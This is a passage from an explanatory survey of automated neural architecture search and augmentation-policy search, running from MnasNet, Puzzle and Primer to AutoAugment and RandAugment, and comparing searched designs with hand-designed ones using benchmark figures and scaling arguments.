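The exponent comes from the observation that doubling latency usually raises accuracy by about 5 percent in relative terms. The added latency alone multiplies the reward by $2^{-0.07}\approx 0.953$, and $1.05\times 0.953\approx 1$, so the slower and faster networks have about the same reward.

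The team set a target latency of 75 ms. The hand-designed MobileNetV2 meets it exactly, with 72.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet, so its reward is 0.720. The small NASNet is more accurate, at 74.0 percent, but its higher latency lowers its reward to 0.695. The search found MnasNet-A1, which has 75.2 percent accuracy, a latency of 78 ms and a reward of 0.750.

The controller sampled about 8,000 networks. Each was trained on ImageNet for only five epochs and run on a real phone, and 15 of the best were then trained fully. One search took 4.5 days on 64 TPUv2 devices, Google's machine-learning chips. The search space allowed different layers in different parts of the network, whereas NASNet repeated the same cells throughout. But it stayed close to MobileNetV2. In each part, the search could add or remove one layer and make the layers a quarter narrower or wider.

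The team also tested the new reward in NASNet's old search space. The resulting network had 72.0 percent accuracy at 100 ms, which was slower than the hand-designed MobileNetV2 and no more accurate. The search beat MobileNetV2 only when people also gave it a better search space.

### Latency tables and one network for many devices

Two methods from 2018 made this kind of search much cheaper by using gradient descent, as DARTS does. They were FBNet, by Bichen Wu and colleagues, and ProxylessNAS, by Han Cai, Ligeng Zhu and Song Han. A measurement on a phone has no gradient, so the search needs a formula for latency. FBNet's designers timed every candidate operation once and stored the times in a lookup table, while ProxylessNAS used a model that predicts them. If the device runs layers one after another, their times roughly add up. Suppose layer $l$ uses operation $i$, which takes time $t_{l,i}$,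 with probability $p_{l,i}$. The expected latency is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{LAT}] = \sum_l\sum_i p_{l,i}\,t_{l,i} .$$

If a softmax over adjustable numbers $\alpha_{l,i}$ produces the probabilities, differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{LAT}]}{\partial\alpha_{l,i}} = p_{l,i}\,(t_{l,i}-\bar t_l),$$

where $\bar t_l$ is the layer's current average time. Gradient descent therefore makes an operation less likely if it is slower than that average, unless it reduces the error enough to compensate. ProxylessNAS adds a multiple of the expected latency to the training loss, and FBNet multiplies the loss by a power of the latency's logarithm.

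Each new device still needed its own search. Once-for-All, which Cai and colleagues published in 2019, trains one large network that contains many smaller ones of different depths, widths and filter sizes. Training begins with the full network and gradually brings in the smaller ones. For a new device, a program chooses one of these networks using a latency table and a small model that predicts accuracy. Unlike the winner of an ENAS search, the chosen network can use its existing weights without retraining.

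### What people designed in MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet

*Searching for MobileNetV3* (Howard, Sandler and colleagues, 2019) combined two search methods with manual changes. The larger network began as MnasNet-A1. A second search method, NetAdapt, then adjusted the width of individual layers. At each step it proposed changes that would each cut latency by at least 1 percent of the starting value, briefly trained each changed network, and kept the one with the best ratio of accuracy change to latency reduction.

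People made the remaining changes, some of which lay outside the search space. They rearranged the last layers, which saved 7 ms, and halved the number of filters in the first layer, which saved another 2 ms. They also replaced Swish in the second half of the network with an approximation that phones can compute quickly:

$$\text{h-swish}(x) = x\,\frac{\min(\max(x+3,\,0),\,6)}{6} .$$

Using the h-swish activation function instead of ReLU raised accuracy from 74.5 to 75.2 percent and added about 1 ms. MobileNetV3-Large matched MnasNet-A1's accuracy and took 51 ms on the same phone, compared with 71 ms for MnasNet-A1. Hand-made changes to the first and last layers account for nearly half of that saving. MobileNetV2 took 64 ms and was 3.2 points less accurate than MobileNetV3-Large.

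Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le used a similar search for EfficientNet (2019), but counted multiply-adds instead of measuring latency because they were not targeting a particular device. The search produced only the smallest network, EfficientNet-B0, which reached 77.1 percent accuracy. Tan and Le devised a rule for scaling it up to larger versions. For a chosen number $\phi$, the rule multiplies depth by $1.2^{\phi}$, width by $1.1^{\phi}$ and image resolution by $1.15^{\phi}$. Computation grows in proportion to depth and to the squares of width and resolution, so raising $\phi$ by one multiplies computation by $1.2\times1.1^2\times1.15^2\approx1.9$. The largest network in the original family, B7, reached 84.3 percent.

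### RegNet, ConvNeXt and MobileNetV4

Human designers soon produced strong rivals. For RegNet (2020), Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues at Facebook trained samples of several hundred small networks and compared the distributions of their errors. They then narrowed the design space by hand, keeping restrictions that simplified it without making typical networks worse. One restriction was that width should grow roughly linearly with depth. Under comparable training recipes, RegNets beat EfficientNets at medium and large sizes, though not at the smallest, and ran up to five times faster on GPUs. EfficientNet was probably slower in part because its search objective included operation count but not latency.

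Zhuang Liu and colleagues published ConvNeXt in 2022. They developed it without automated search, by redesigning ResNet-50 step by step with ideas borrowed from Transformers. A modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 78.8 percent, and the changes to the architecture raised it to 82.0 percent.

*MobileNetV4* (Qin, Leichner and colleagues, 2024) then brought the ConvNeXt block into a search. The researchers designed a flexible block with two optional filters. Depending on which filters are present, it becomes MobileNetV2's block, one like ConvNeXt's, a Transformer's feed-forward layer or a new type with both. The search chose the block types, the filter sizes and the number of blocks. The researchers fixed the first and last layers and put attention in the later stages of some versions. The search often chose the new type in early layers and the ConvNeXt and feed-forward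 types near the end.

Letting the search choose among four block types added little accuracy. With all four, it found a network with 83.3 percent accuracy. With only the ConvNeXt-like block, it reached 83.2 percent at almost the same latency, but with 11 percent more computation. With only MobileNetV2's block, it reached 82.3 percent. A single block that people had already designed therefore gave most of the improvement over MobileNetV2's block.

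On phones, the searched networks still have a clear advantage. MobileNetV4-Conv-L reaches 82.9 percent accuracy in 60 ms on a Pixel 6 processor, while a ConvNeXt with 83.1 percent takes 315 ms. The gap is much smaller on a Pixel 7's graphics chip, where they take 38 ms and 45 ms. MobileOne-S4 is a fairer comparison because people designed it for phones. It reaches 79.4 percent in 27 ms on the Pixel 6, while MobileNetV4-Conv-M reaches 79.9 percent in 11 ms.

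Part of the apparent progress came from training recipes. When Qin and colleagues retrained the older networks with modern recipes, MobileNetV2 gained 1.4 points of accuracy and MobileNetV3 gained 0.3, so MobileNetV3's lead over MobileNetV2 shrank from 3.2 to 2.1 points. For the largest MobileNetV4, extra data and distillation (training a network to imitate a stronger one) raised accuracy from 83.4 to 87.0 percent without changing the architecture.

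Google released the MobileNetV4 models, and the industry group MLCommons adopted Conv-L for version 4.0 of its benchmark for mobile devices.

### Puzzle: searching inside a trained language model

*Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) searched for faster versions of an existing language model to avoid training every candidate from scratch. The team, at NVIDIA, started from Llama-3.1-70B, Meta's 80-layer model. Each layer had six options for attention, including storing fewer keys and values, replacing attention with a single matrix, and removing it entirely. Each layer also had nine options for the feed-forward sublayer. This makes 54 combinations per layer and $54^{80}$, or about $10^{138}$, possible models.

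Each alternative sublayer first trains separately to reproduce the output of the original. A program then inserts one alternative at a time into the otherwise unchanged model and measures how far the model's predictions shift. It also measures running time and memory on the target GPU. Let $d_{ij}$ be the shift from using option $j$ in layer $i$, let $t_{ij}$ and $m_{ij}$ be its time and memory, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the search selects it and 0 otherwise. In simplified form, the search solves

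$$\min_x \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}x_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j x_{ij}=1,\quad \sum_{i,j}t_{ij}x_{ij}\le T,\quad \sum_{i,j}m_{ij}x_{ij}\le M ,$$

where the first constraint applies to every layer, $T$ is the time limit and $M$ the memory limit. A standard solver finds a good answer within seconds.

Adding up the harm from separate replacements ignores the fact that a change in one layer alters the input to the next. To repair the resulting errors, the team trained the whole selected model to imitate the original. This took 45 billion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion used to train the original. The result, Nemotron-51B, kept 98.4 percent of the original's accuracy on average over 11 benchmarks and generated up to 2.17 times as many tokens per second on each GPU.

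Random architectures did much worse here than in the DARTS search space. The team assembled a model at random from the same trained pieces as Nemotron-51B, with the same speed, and trained both on another 10 billion tokens. The random model averaged 74.0 on two benchmarks, compared with 84.3 for Nemotron-51B and 85.5 for the original model. A simple method that chose options one layer at a time also did badly. Before the final training, its model scored 70.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 78.4 percent for the solver's choice. The team tested only one random model, which is a weaker baseline than the best of many. Even so, this search space contains many poor combinations, so a good search strategy has much more to gain than in the DARTS space.

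NVIDIA released Nemotron-51B, along with a 49-billion-parameter model and a 253-billion-parameter model derived from Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. The approach was still in use in October 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how NVIDIA cut a mixture-of-experts model from 120 to 74 billion parameters to fit a 24-gigabyte memory budget, which leaves at most 2.6 bits for each weight. A small trainable component, the architecture router, chooses the smaller architecture. It is trained to preserve the original model's behavior and meet the target size, with a separate loss for each goal. NVIDIA released this model too.

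### Jet-Nemotron: where to keep full attention

In *Jet-Nemotron*, another NVIDIA project, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) searched for a way to replace most of a model's full attention with linear attention. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and froze its feed-forward weights during the search. They added a linear-attention path beside the original one in each layer and trained with randomly chosen paths at each step. They then searched for the few layers where full attention helped most. Only two layers were critical for MMLU, and tests of finding information in a text depended on different ones.

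The team next compared five existing kinds of linear attention, designed a new one called JetBlock by hand, and tried nine settings for its key size, value size and number of heads. Scores rose over these steps as follows.

| Step | How the team made the choice | MMLU | Math | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 52.8 | 26.5 | 62.6 |
| Position of full attention | automated search | 55.8 | 31.2 | 66.6 |
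| Kind of linear attention | comparison of human designs | 55.6 | 32.3 | 69.3 |
| JetBlock | design by hand | 56.3 | 32.8 | 69.9 |
| Sizes and number of heads | small grid search | 58.1 | 34.9 | 70.4 |

The two search steps contributed 4.8 of the 5.3 points gained on MMLU and 6.8 of the 8.4 gained in math. These shares might change if the steps were run in a different order, and JetBlock itself builds on Gated DeltaNet, which people designed. Still, deciding where to put known components improved scores more than inventing a new one.

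After further training, the finished two-billion-parameter model scored 60.8 on MMLU, against 59.5 for the Qwen model it started from. With texts of 64,000 tokens, it generated about 12 times as many tokens per second as the Qwen model. Its average math score rose from 38.4 to 49.6, but the extra training included more high-quality math data, so the gain cannot be attributed to the architecture alone.

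### Liquid AI: search with the phone in the loop

The company Liquid AI did train its candidate networks, but at sizes small enough for phones. Its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes running every candidate on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra and a laptop processor. The search discarded candidates that were too slow or used too much memory. It scored trained candidates on more than 50 internal tests of quality, and kept those that no other candidate beat on quality, speed and memory together.

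The candidates included many kinds of linear attention, yet the search repeatedly chose a simpler design. Most layers were short convolutions with gates, which scale each number according to the input:

$$(B, C, \tilde h) = \mathrm{Linear}(h), \qquad o = \mathrm{Linear}_{\text{out}}\big(C\odot \mathrm{Conv}_3(B\odot\tilde h)\big) .$$

Here $h$ holds the token vectors, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\mathrm{Conv}_3$ combines each token with its two predecessors. In the model with 1.2 billion parameters, 10 of the 16 layers have this form and six use attention. Adding linear attention did not improve quality within the same limits and usually made the model slower or larger.

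Liquid AI released the models with open weights. On a Galaxy S25, the 1.2-billion-parameter model processes a 4,000-token prompt at 222 tokens per second. This searched design is faster than Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, at 130, but slower than Google's Gemma-3-1B, at 295.

Other teams have continued this work with small language models. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) presents hybrid models from a search for low latency. A version designed for few parameters instead of low latency beat all the 500-million-parameter baselines by more than 1.2 percent on commonsense reasoning. *LLMForge* (2026) extends hardware-aware search to several kinds of hardware.

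### Why search worked here

One likely reason is that speed and memory are easy to measure. Liquid AI's earlier prototype, STAR, judged quality by how well a model predicted text and efficiency by the size of its stored keys and values. Neither measure reliably predicted task scores or performance on a device. The company found that measuring task scores and on-device performance directly mattered much more than the details of the search space or method, although its account of the search gives no figures for this. The *MnasNet* experiment with NASNet's old cells suggests that the search space can matter a great deal too.

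Quality is harder to measure than speed, and a search can overfit the measure it uses. In one test, Bercovich and colleagues scored the replacement pieces for a smaller Llama model by their accuracy on half of MMLU's subjects. The resulting model did 1.3 points better on the other half than a model built with their usual scoring method. But it scored only 7.57 out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while the other model scored 8.06.

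Search also has an advantage when each new device needs its own network, because a team can rerun a search more easily than it can redesign a network by hand. Qin and colleagues found that MobileNetV3 ran well on the phone processors its designers had tuned it for, but poorly on graphics chips and other accelerators. Puzzle's solver can reuse the same trained pieces for a new target, and needs only new measurements of speed and memory. The advantage is smaller if one network suits many devices. When Qin and colleagues restricted their search space to components whose speeds correlated well across devices, a search for a single type of chip produced networks that were fast on nearly all the hardware they tested.

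The third reason is that these searches could test candidates at or near their final size. When Tan and colleagues shrank MnasNet-A1 to run in about 22 ms, its accuracy was 64.1 percent. Two networks from a new search at that latency reached 64.9 and 66.0 percent. Howard and colleagues' small network, which came from a separate search, was likewise nearly three points more accurate than a shrunken version of their large one.

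Puzzle and Jet-Nemotron do this for larger language models by evaluating changes inside a trained model. This avoids having to transfer results across scales, but it requires a strong model that someone has already designed and trained. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that an architecture found this way may not be the best to train from scratch.

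## Searching for a better Transformer

Puzzle and Jet-Nemotron test changes inside a model that is already trained. A team looking for an architecture to train from scratch has to compare small networks instead and hope that the best one stays ahead at larger sizes. Google researchers first tried this on the Transformer in 2019, and later studies have tested how well such gains carry over.

### The Evolved Transformer

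*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) searched for a better translation model. The original Transformer has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The search designed a repeated cell of six blocks for the encoder and another of eight blocks for the decoder. As in NASNet, every block takes two inputs. For each input, the search chose a layer type, a normalization, an output size and an activation function (a simple formula applied to each number separately). These options allow about $7\times10^{115}$ models.

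Evolution started from copies of the Transformer instead of random designs, and this made a large difference. In preliminary searches, the team compared the winning designs by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The Transformer had a perplexity of 4.75. Searches that started from it reached 4.50 on average, while searches that started from random designs reached only 5.23, which is worse than the Transformer.

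The team found no proxy task that predicted translation quality well enough, so it searched on the real task and saved compute by stopping weak candidates early. Each candidate trained for 60,000 steps. After the first 5,000 candidates, the population's average score became a hurdle, and only later candidates that beat it trained for another 60,000 steps. Those that also beat a second hurdle trained for a further 120,000. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates did not pass the first hurdle. The search used 979 million training steps, while training every candidate for the full 240,000 steps would have taken 3.6 billion. At the Transformer's speed, 979 million steps take about 32,600 hours on one TPU v2 chip, or 1,360 chip-days.

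The winning design, the Evolved Transformer, kept the later part of each Transformer block almost unchanged and added wide convolutions in parallel branches to the earlier part. So and colleagues compared the two architectures by BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. The Evolved Transformer led by 0.7 points at 7 million parameters, by 0.5 at 61 million, the size used in the search, and by only 0.2 at 210 million. A version with 37.6 percent fewer parameters matched the largest Transformer. The team suspected that the big models were overfitting, and found that making them deeper worked better than making them wider. With both architectures deepened, the lead was 0.3 points.

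### Tests at other sizes and in other code

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer in a single codebase. They trained each version on the same data with the same settings, and kept either the parameter count or the computation close to that of a 223-million-parameter Transformer. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. The changes that helped mostly were small (a different activation function or normalization), made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. The Evolved Transformer was among the architectures that generally did poorly.

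The fixed settings may have put some designs at a disadvantage. In its original tests, the Evolved Transformer did best with a cosine learning-rate schedule, but Narang and colleagues used an inverse-square-root schedule, closer to the one that had worked best for the Transformer. Errors in the rebuilt code are a less likely explanation. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check it, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

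Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) also varied model size in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on language tasks. The Evolved Transformer's scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, changed relative to the Transformer's as follows.

| Size | Transformer: parameters | Transformer: score | Evolved Transformer: parameters | Evolved Transformer: score |
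|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 million | 56.9 | 19 million | 57.1 |
| Small | 60 million | 65.3 | 79 million | 66.2 |
| Base | 223 million | 74.0 | 218 million | 70.5 |
| Large | 738 million | 78.3 | 1.0 billion | 77.1 |
| XL | 2.9 billion | 81.5 | 2.2 billion | 78.3 |

The lead at small sizes is weak evidence, since the small Evolved Transformer had a third more parameters and still did worse on two other sets of tests. The deficit at larger sizes is clearer. The largest Evolved Transformer had fewer parameters than the Transformer it was compared with but used 12 percent more computation per pass. Across all ten architectures, the plain Transformer improved fastest with scale, although it was not the best at every size. The Performer architecture, which approximates attention with less computation, barely improved. Going from base to large reduced its pre-training loss by 2.7 percent,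 compared with 8.4 percent for the Transformer.

### How the winner at small scale can lose at large scale

Loss often falls with training compute $C$ roughly as a power law, $L(C)=a\,C^{-k}$. The constant $a$ sets the loss at $C=1$, and the exponent $k$ sets how fast it falls. Suppose $C=1$ is the compute that a search spends on one candidate, and take two invented designs, one searched and one made by hand:

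$$L_{\text{search}}(C)=3.80\,C^{-0.050},\qquad L_{\text{hand}}(C)=4.00\,C^{-0.060} .$$

| Compute $C$ | Searched design | Hand-made design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| 10,000 | 2.40 | 2.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.90 | 1.75 |

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute at which the curves cross:

$$C^{*}=\left(\frac{a_{\text{hand}}}{a_{\text{search}}}\right)^{1/(k_{\text{hand}}-k_{\text{search}})}=\left(\frac{4.00}{3.80}\right)^{100}\approx 169 .$$

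A search that scores candidates at $C=1$ will rank the first design higher, no matter how accurately it measures the losses or how many candidates it tries. But if two designs have the same exponent, their curves never cross, so the one that is better at small scale stays better at larger scales.

### Primer

Google's second architecture search, *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021), produced evidence of equal exponents. It looked for a language model that reaches a low loss within a fixed training budget. The candidates were short programs made of basic operations such as addition, logarithm and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of these operations, but a program could build it from them. In this space, 78 percent of random programs as long as the Transformer's became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, so evolution again started from copies of the Transformer.

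The search tested about 25,000 programs in models of about 35 million parameters. Early stopping cut the average run to 1.1 hours on a TPU v2 chip, or roughly 27,500 chip-hours in total. In the team's largest comparison, training each 1.9-billion-parameter model took about 71,800 chip-hours on newer TPU v4s, more than the whole search.

People then edited the winning program. They dropped steps with no effect, such as multiplying some values by −1.12, and a sharing of weights between queries and keys that generally hurt. They also removed a very wide feed-forward layer, which had helped greatly at 35 million parameters but did less for larger models. Two changes accounted for most of the gain. One was a small convolution after the query, key and value projections, which mixes each token's vector with those of the two tokens before it. The other was to square the output of the activation function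 ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}^2(x)=\max(0,x)^2 .$$

Between 23 and 385 million parameters, the loss curves for Primer and the Transformer were roughly parallel on a logarithmic plot, so their exponents were about equal. If Primer needs $1/b$ of the Transformer's compute to reach any given loss, then its loss at compute $C$ is $L_{\text{Primer}}(C)=a\,(bC)^{-k}$, and $b$ is the same at every scale. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer matched a standard Transformer with a third of the training compute, in predicting text and on 27 other tasks.

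How much compute Primer saves depends on the model it is compared with. The best-known figure is a 4.2-fold saving over T5, an earlier Google model, at 537 million parameters. T5 needed 15,700 TPU v3 hours to reach a perplexity of 13.25, and Primer needed 3,800. But a T5 with three known improvements, Swish, a gate and a simpler normalization, needed only 4,600, so Primer saved about a sixth of the compute. The advantage grew with longer training. To reach a perplexity of 12.69, Primer needed 8,300 hours, about half the 16,500 that the improved T5 needed. The threefold saving at 1.9 billion parameters came from a comparison that did not include the improved T5. In a brief test on encoder-decoder models, Primer did no better than the improved Transformer.

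### The parts that survived

Swish is the most widely used product of these searches. Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le presented it in *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) as a one-line replacement for ReLU:

$$\mathrm{Swish}_{\beta}(x)=x\cdot\sigma(\beta x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Language models use it inside a gate that people designed. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer multiplied the output of Swish by a second projection of the same input. The resulting feed-forward layer, called SwiGLU, is

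$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\big(\mathrm{Swish}_1(xW)\odot xV\big)\,W_2 ,$$

where $W$, $V$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices. SwiGLU fixes $\beta$ at 1. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, calls Swish the first activation function from an automated search, but credits the version with $\beta=1$ to Stefan Elfwing and colleagues, who had proposed it by hand.

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU, which contains the Swish function. The 2026 models in *K2-Horizon* and *DeepSeek-V4* also use Swish. Squared ReLU is less common, though NVIDIA used it in its 2025 Nemotron-H models.

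Swish seems to contribute little to SwiGLU's success. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama-style model of 1.2 billion parameters and 19 modified versions on the same 23 billion tokens. Replacing Swish in the gate with GELU, a similar human-designed curve, left average accuracy on 12 benchmarks at 48.3 percent. Squared ReLU without a gate reached 48.8 percent, which is 2.4 standard deviations above the baseline's average over three runs, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the 19 changes tested. Squared ReLU can also be seen as a simplification of a human design, because it equals one of Shazeer's gated layers with its two projections set to the same weights, as So and colleagues had pointed out.

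### Searches over hybrid models

Newer searches decide how to combine attention with other kinds of layer. *STAR* (Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues, 2024) encoded a model as a string of numbers that gives the type of each layer and which layers share weights or stored results. An evolutionary algorithm combined and mutated 16 such strings over 18 generations. Each candidate had about 125 million parameters and trained on 1.3 billion tokens. When the search optimized only for quality, the best designs averaged about 51.0 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 49.5 for a hand-designed hybrid of attention and recurrent layers and 48.8 for a Transformer.

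The team at Liquid AI also evolved designs for both quality and a small cache, the memory that a model needs for earlier tokens. It enlarged one of these designs roughly ninefold, to 1.1 billion parameters. The enlarged model averaged 59.0 percent accuracy on six benchmarks, the same as the hand-designed hybrid, but its cache took 86 megabytes instead of 136. A Transformer scored 57.4 percent and needed 805 megabytes. That the memory saving persisted at this size is less surprising than a lasting gain in quality would be, because cache size follows directly from the choice of layers. The result provides little evidence about the designs evolved for quality alone.

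*Composer*, a Meta project by Acun, Sinha and colleagues (2026), runs a simpler search, for the best order in which to stack a model's attention and feed-forward layers. The standard Transformer alternates them one to one. *Composer* trains tiny models with 6 or 16 layers, uses the results to choose which orders to try next, and then takes the most common layer type at each position among the best candidates. To enlarge the result about a thousandfold, it either stacks copies of the pattern or stretches each group of layers.

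The 6-layer search chose two attention layers followed by four feed-forward layers. At one billion parameters, a model built by stacking this pattern had a loss of 2.77 and an average accuracy of 60.8 percent on six benchmarks, against 2.80 and 58.7 percent for the Llama 3.2 architecture trained on the same data. The searched designs also trained 1.25 times as fast on average. The Sandwich Transformer, an older hand-designed reordering, matched the loss of 2.77 but had a lower accuracy of 59.9 percent. Acun and colleagues report gains from 350 million to 8 billion parameters, but their training runs were short. The largest compute budget in their comparison across sizes, $4\times10^{20}$ operations, would train a 3-billion-parameter model on only about 22 billion tokens.

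STAR and Composer arrange types of layer that people had already invented. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that narrow search spaces may be why architecture search did not discover attention before people did. For example, no search within the DARTS space could have found attention.

One search builds models from operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, and it can start from random designs. A language model receives a whole text at once during training but must not use later tokens to predict earlier ones. Hand-designed attention layers hide the later tokens with a mask, but a random combination of operations may leak them. The search program therefore tracks which values contain information about later tokens, and either masks those values or rules out the operation. The search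 found competitive models, but only at small scale. The models for synthetic tasks had about 300,000 parameters or fewer, and those for simple text had fewer than 20 million.

### Whether small-scale rankings hold

To check its small-scale scores, Composer trained five candidates from across the ranking of its 6-layer search at one billion parameters. The rank correlation between the two sizes averaged 0.97. But the candidates differed enormously. One had only feed-forward layers and another had only attention, and both did badly at both sizes.

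Zhao and colleagues compared much more similar designs and got a very different result. They retrained some of their modified models at 3 billion parameters, and all nine that finished stayed on the same side of the baseline as before. But among the seven that had looked better than the baseline, the rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27. The gains were small and most versions had only one run, so noise could explain much of the reshuffling. That is also a problem for search, because its later stages consist largely of choosing between good candidates with similar scores.

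Loss can also be misleading. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on models with 1.2 billion parameters, one replacement for the softmax in attention raised validation loss by only 2.4 percent but lowered average accuracy by 16 percentage points.

A search can select a poor design even when the size stays the same. In *STrans*, Jia (2026) applied a DARTS-style search to Transformers that forecast time series such as electricity use and exchange rates. The search covered five kinds of attention, along with normalizations, activation functions and replacements for the residual connection. Complex searched designs often failed badly, while simpler ones generalized better, a pattern Jia calls "search overfitting". The selected designs improved on earlier models for some datasets, by 5.6 percent for exchange rates. On two electricity datasets, though, the hand-designed PatchTST had a lower squared error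 in seven of eight comparisons.

### Correcting for size

Defenders of search can reply that it could train each candidate at several sizes, fit $a$ and $k$, and choose the design with the lowest predicted loss at the target size, instead of ranking candidates at a single size. *Primer* gives this some support, because the curves So and colleagues fitted to models of up to 385 million parameters were consistent with a gain at 1.9 billion.

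Small measurement errors can greatly shift the predicted crossing. In the invented example above, suppose the search trains both designs at $C=1$ and $C=10$. Exact measurements would put the crossing at $C=169$, but if the hand-made design's measured loss at $C=10$ were 1 percent too high, the fitted curves would cross at about $C=8{,}400$. Training at more sizes and repeating runs would reduce this error, but would leave less compute for trying other candidates.

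The choice of small task matters too. Acun and colleagues first shrank the model and its training text together, using published scaling laws to keep them in proportion, and trained candidates with 4 million parameters on 99 million tokens of web text. At one billion parameters, the winner was only slightly better than Llama 3.2, and its lead shrank with longer training. They found better designs using synthetic puzzles about copying and recalling tokens. The scaling laws describe how much text suits a model of a given size, but they do not guarantee that architectures will rank in the same order at small and large sizes.

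A smooth curve fitted to smaller models can also miss failures at larger scale. HybridNorm, which rearranges the normalization steps, was one of only two changes in Zhao and colleagues' study with a statistically significant benefit at 1.2 billion parameters after correction. At 3 billion, training broke down within 3,500 steps with each of three random seeds. Tuning the training recipe for HybridNorm might have prevented this, but the search would then have to tune the recipe for each candidate.

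## AutoAugment: a learned policy overtaken by simpler rules

Data augmentation is part of the training recipe. It randomly alters training images, for example by shifting or mirroring them, and keeps their labels. The network trains on many versions of each image and learns that such changes do not affect the answer. Which changes are safe depends on the data. Mirroring is safe for a photo of a cat, for example, but not for an image of the digit 3. People chose these changes by hand until 2018, when Google researchers used a controller much like NASNet's to search for them. The networks and datasets stay fixed in this kind of search, so it is easier than in architecture search to separate what the search contributed from what people had already supplied.

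### How AutoAugment searched

*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) began with a list of 16 image operations. Fourteen came from a standard Python image library, including rotation, shearing, contrast adjustment and color inversion. The other two were cutout and SamplePairing, which blends in a second image.

A policy in this search space has five sub-policies, each with two operations in a fixed order. Every operation $o$ has a strength $m$, with ten possible values, and a probability $p$, with eleven:

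$$\bar o(x;p,m)=\begin{cases} o(x;m) & \text{with probability } p,\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For each image, the training program picks one sub-policy at random. One sub-policy that the search found for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, shears the image with probability 0.9 and then inverts its colors with probability 0.8. As a result, 72 percent of the images that get this sub-policy undergo both changes, and 2 percent undergo neither. The search chooses from $(16\times10\times11)^{10}\approx2.9\times10^{32}$ possible policies.

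The controller makes 30 choices to specify a policy. As in NASNet, it learns from the accuracy of a small network trained with that policy. It tried about 15,000 policies for each dataset. To reduce computation, AutoAugment used a proxy task with only 4,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 6,000 images from 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAugment then combined the five best policies into one with 25 sub-policies. The searches took 5,000 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10, 1,000 for SVHN and 15,000 for ImageNet.

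The learned policy cut the lowest published error on CIFAR-10 from 2.1 to 1.5 percent. On ImageNet it raised the accuracy of AmoebaNet-C, an evolved network, from 83.1 to 83.5 percent. The ImageNet policy also reduced errors on five other image datasets, for example from 6.4 to 5.2 percent on car models, so the search had not simply overfitted one dataset.

### RandAugment: two numbers instead of a policy

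A year later, much the same team replaced the search with a rule that has two settings. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019), in *RandAugment*, dropped the learned probabilities and gave all operations the same strength $M$. For each image, the rule draws $N$ operations at random and applies them one after another:

$$x' = o_N(\cdots o_2(o_1(x;M);M)\cdots;M),\qquad o_i\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(\mathcal O).$$

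The 14 operations in $\mathcal O$ are AutoAugment's, minus cutout, SamplePairing and color inversion, plus one that leaves the image unchanged. The team chose $N$ and $M$ by training the real network on the real dataset with a handful of settings, so it needed no proxy task. Using one strength for every operation did little harm to accuracy. When the team tuned a single operation's strength separately, accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

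Cubuk and colleagues blamed the proxy task for AutoAugment's weaknesses. They trained Wide-ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, at seven widths on CIFAR-10 and found that the best distortion strength rose steadily with width. It also rose with the number of training images, which surprised them because small datasets usually need more protection against overfitting. They suggested that strong distortion may leave too little signal in a small dataset. A search that uses a small network and few images will settle on distortions too weak for the final run.

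The ImageNet results fit this account. AutoAugment and RandAugment both raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 1.3 points. On the larger EfficientNet-B5, AutoAugment added 0.1 points and RandAugment added 0.7. On EfficientNet-B7, AutoAugment added 0.4 and RandAugment added 1.0. RandAugment's best augmentation strength was 9 for ResNet-50 and 17 for EfficientNet-B5.

The trend with model size has held up better at larger scale than the trend with dataset size. In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained Vision Transformers, which apply the Transformer to images, with several levels of RandAugment and other regularization. On ImageNet, every level helped. On a collection ten times as large, with the same total compute, augmentation and regularization hurt all but the largest models. With ten times the compute, they helped more of the models but still hurt the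 smaller ones. The best augmentation strength therefore also depends on the length of training, which a proxy task normally reduces along with model and dataset size.

### TrivialAugment: nothing to tune

Müller and Hutter (2021), in *TrivialAugment*, removed the last two settings. Their rule applies one operation to each image and draws both the operation and its strength at random:

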